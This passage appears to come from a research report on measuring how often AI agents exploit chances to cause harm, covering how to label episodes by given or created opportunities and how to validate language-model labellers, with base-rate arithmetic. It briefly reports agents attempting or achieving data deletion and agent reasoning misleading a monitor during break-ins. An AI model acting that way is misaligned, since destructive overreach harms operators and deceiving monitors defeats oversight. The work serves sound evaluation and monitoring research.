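Episodes 2 and 4 have identical labels under all three definitions, but they call for different responses. In episode 2, only the confirmation step protected the data, so the operator should remove the key. In episode 4, the key was worthless, and the concern is the agent's behaviour. Question 2 of the labelling rule separates the two episodes because, with the confirmation step off, a script could delete the data in episode 2 but would still fail in episode 4. The attempt in episode 4 goes on the separate list, where a developer can find it.

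Episode 3 is the only one with both a given opportunity and a loss, but two of the three definitions exclude it. Access-only labelling does so because the dangerous password is on another machine, and the noticed definition because the agent thought it was running ordinary tests.

All three definitions agree on episode 6, yet the agent destroyed the data. This counts as a created opportunity under question 4. With the full rule, episodes 1, 2, 3 and 5 contain given opportunities, episode 6 contains a created one, and episode 4 contains none.

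### Using a language model as the labeller

People can't read millions of episodes, so a language model will have to do most of the labelling. Researchers already use language models to judge outcomes. Of the 87 evaluations in Bouke's audit that record an out-of-scope effect or a broken specification, 39 check the environment, 23 combine this with a judge, and 21 use only a judge, typically a language model.

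Checks on these judges tend to cover few labels. In one check, either Jaipersaud or Creager agreed with 25 of 30 labels, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 93% for the true rate of agreement.

Even an accurate model can give a badly wrong count when opportunities are rare. Suppose 500 of 100,000 episodes contain an opportunity. A model recognises 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

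| | Episodes | Flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|
| With an opportunity | 500 | 475 |
| Without an opportunity | 99,500 | 995 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,470 |

Only about a third of the flagged episodes contain an opportunity. If the agent does harm in 2% of opportunities, it will do harm in about 0.65% of the flagged episodes.

Checking a random 200 flagged episodes with a script would reveal the problem, since only about 65 would pass. Missed opportunities are harder to find. If the analyst checked 1,000 of the 98,530 unflagged episodes and found no opportunities, there could still be about 380 in the rest, although the true number here is 25. Concentrating these checks on machines whose inventory lists a live credential would be more efficient, with the results weighted to correct for the uneven sampling.

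Operators should give the labelling model the inventory and the actions but not the agent's reasoning, which misled Anthropic's monitor during the break-ins. For every "yes", the model should quote the line in the record that shows the route. Kumar and colleagues similarly require a quotation from a source for each entry in their registry. A quotation lets a person check the label quickly, but doesn't prove that the route works. Operators can also plant working and expired keys in copies of old episodes and check whether the model distinguishes them.

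A second language model is a weaker check than a script, because both models may make the same mistake. For example, both might accept a README file's claim that a database is only a test copy. The operator should also keep a fixed set of episodes with verified labels and test the labelling model on it whenever that model changes. Otherwise, a sudden rise in flagged episodes could mean either that people have become careless with keys or that the new model flags more readily.
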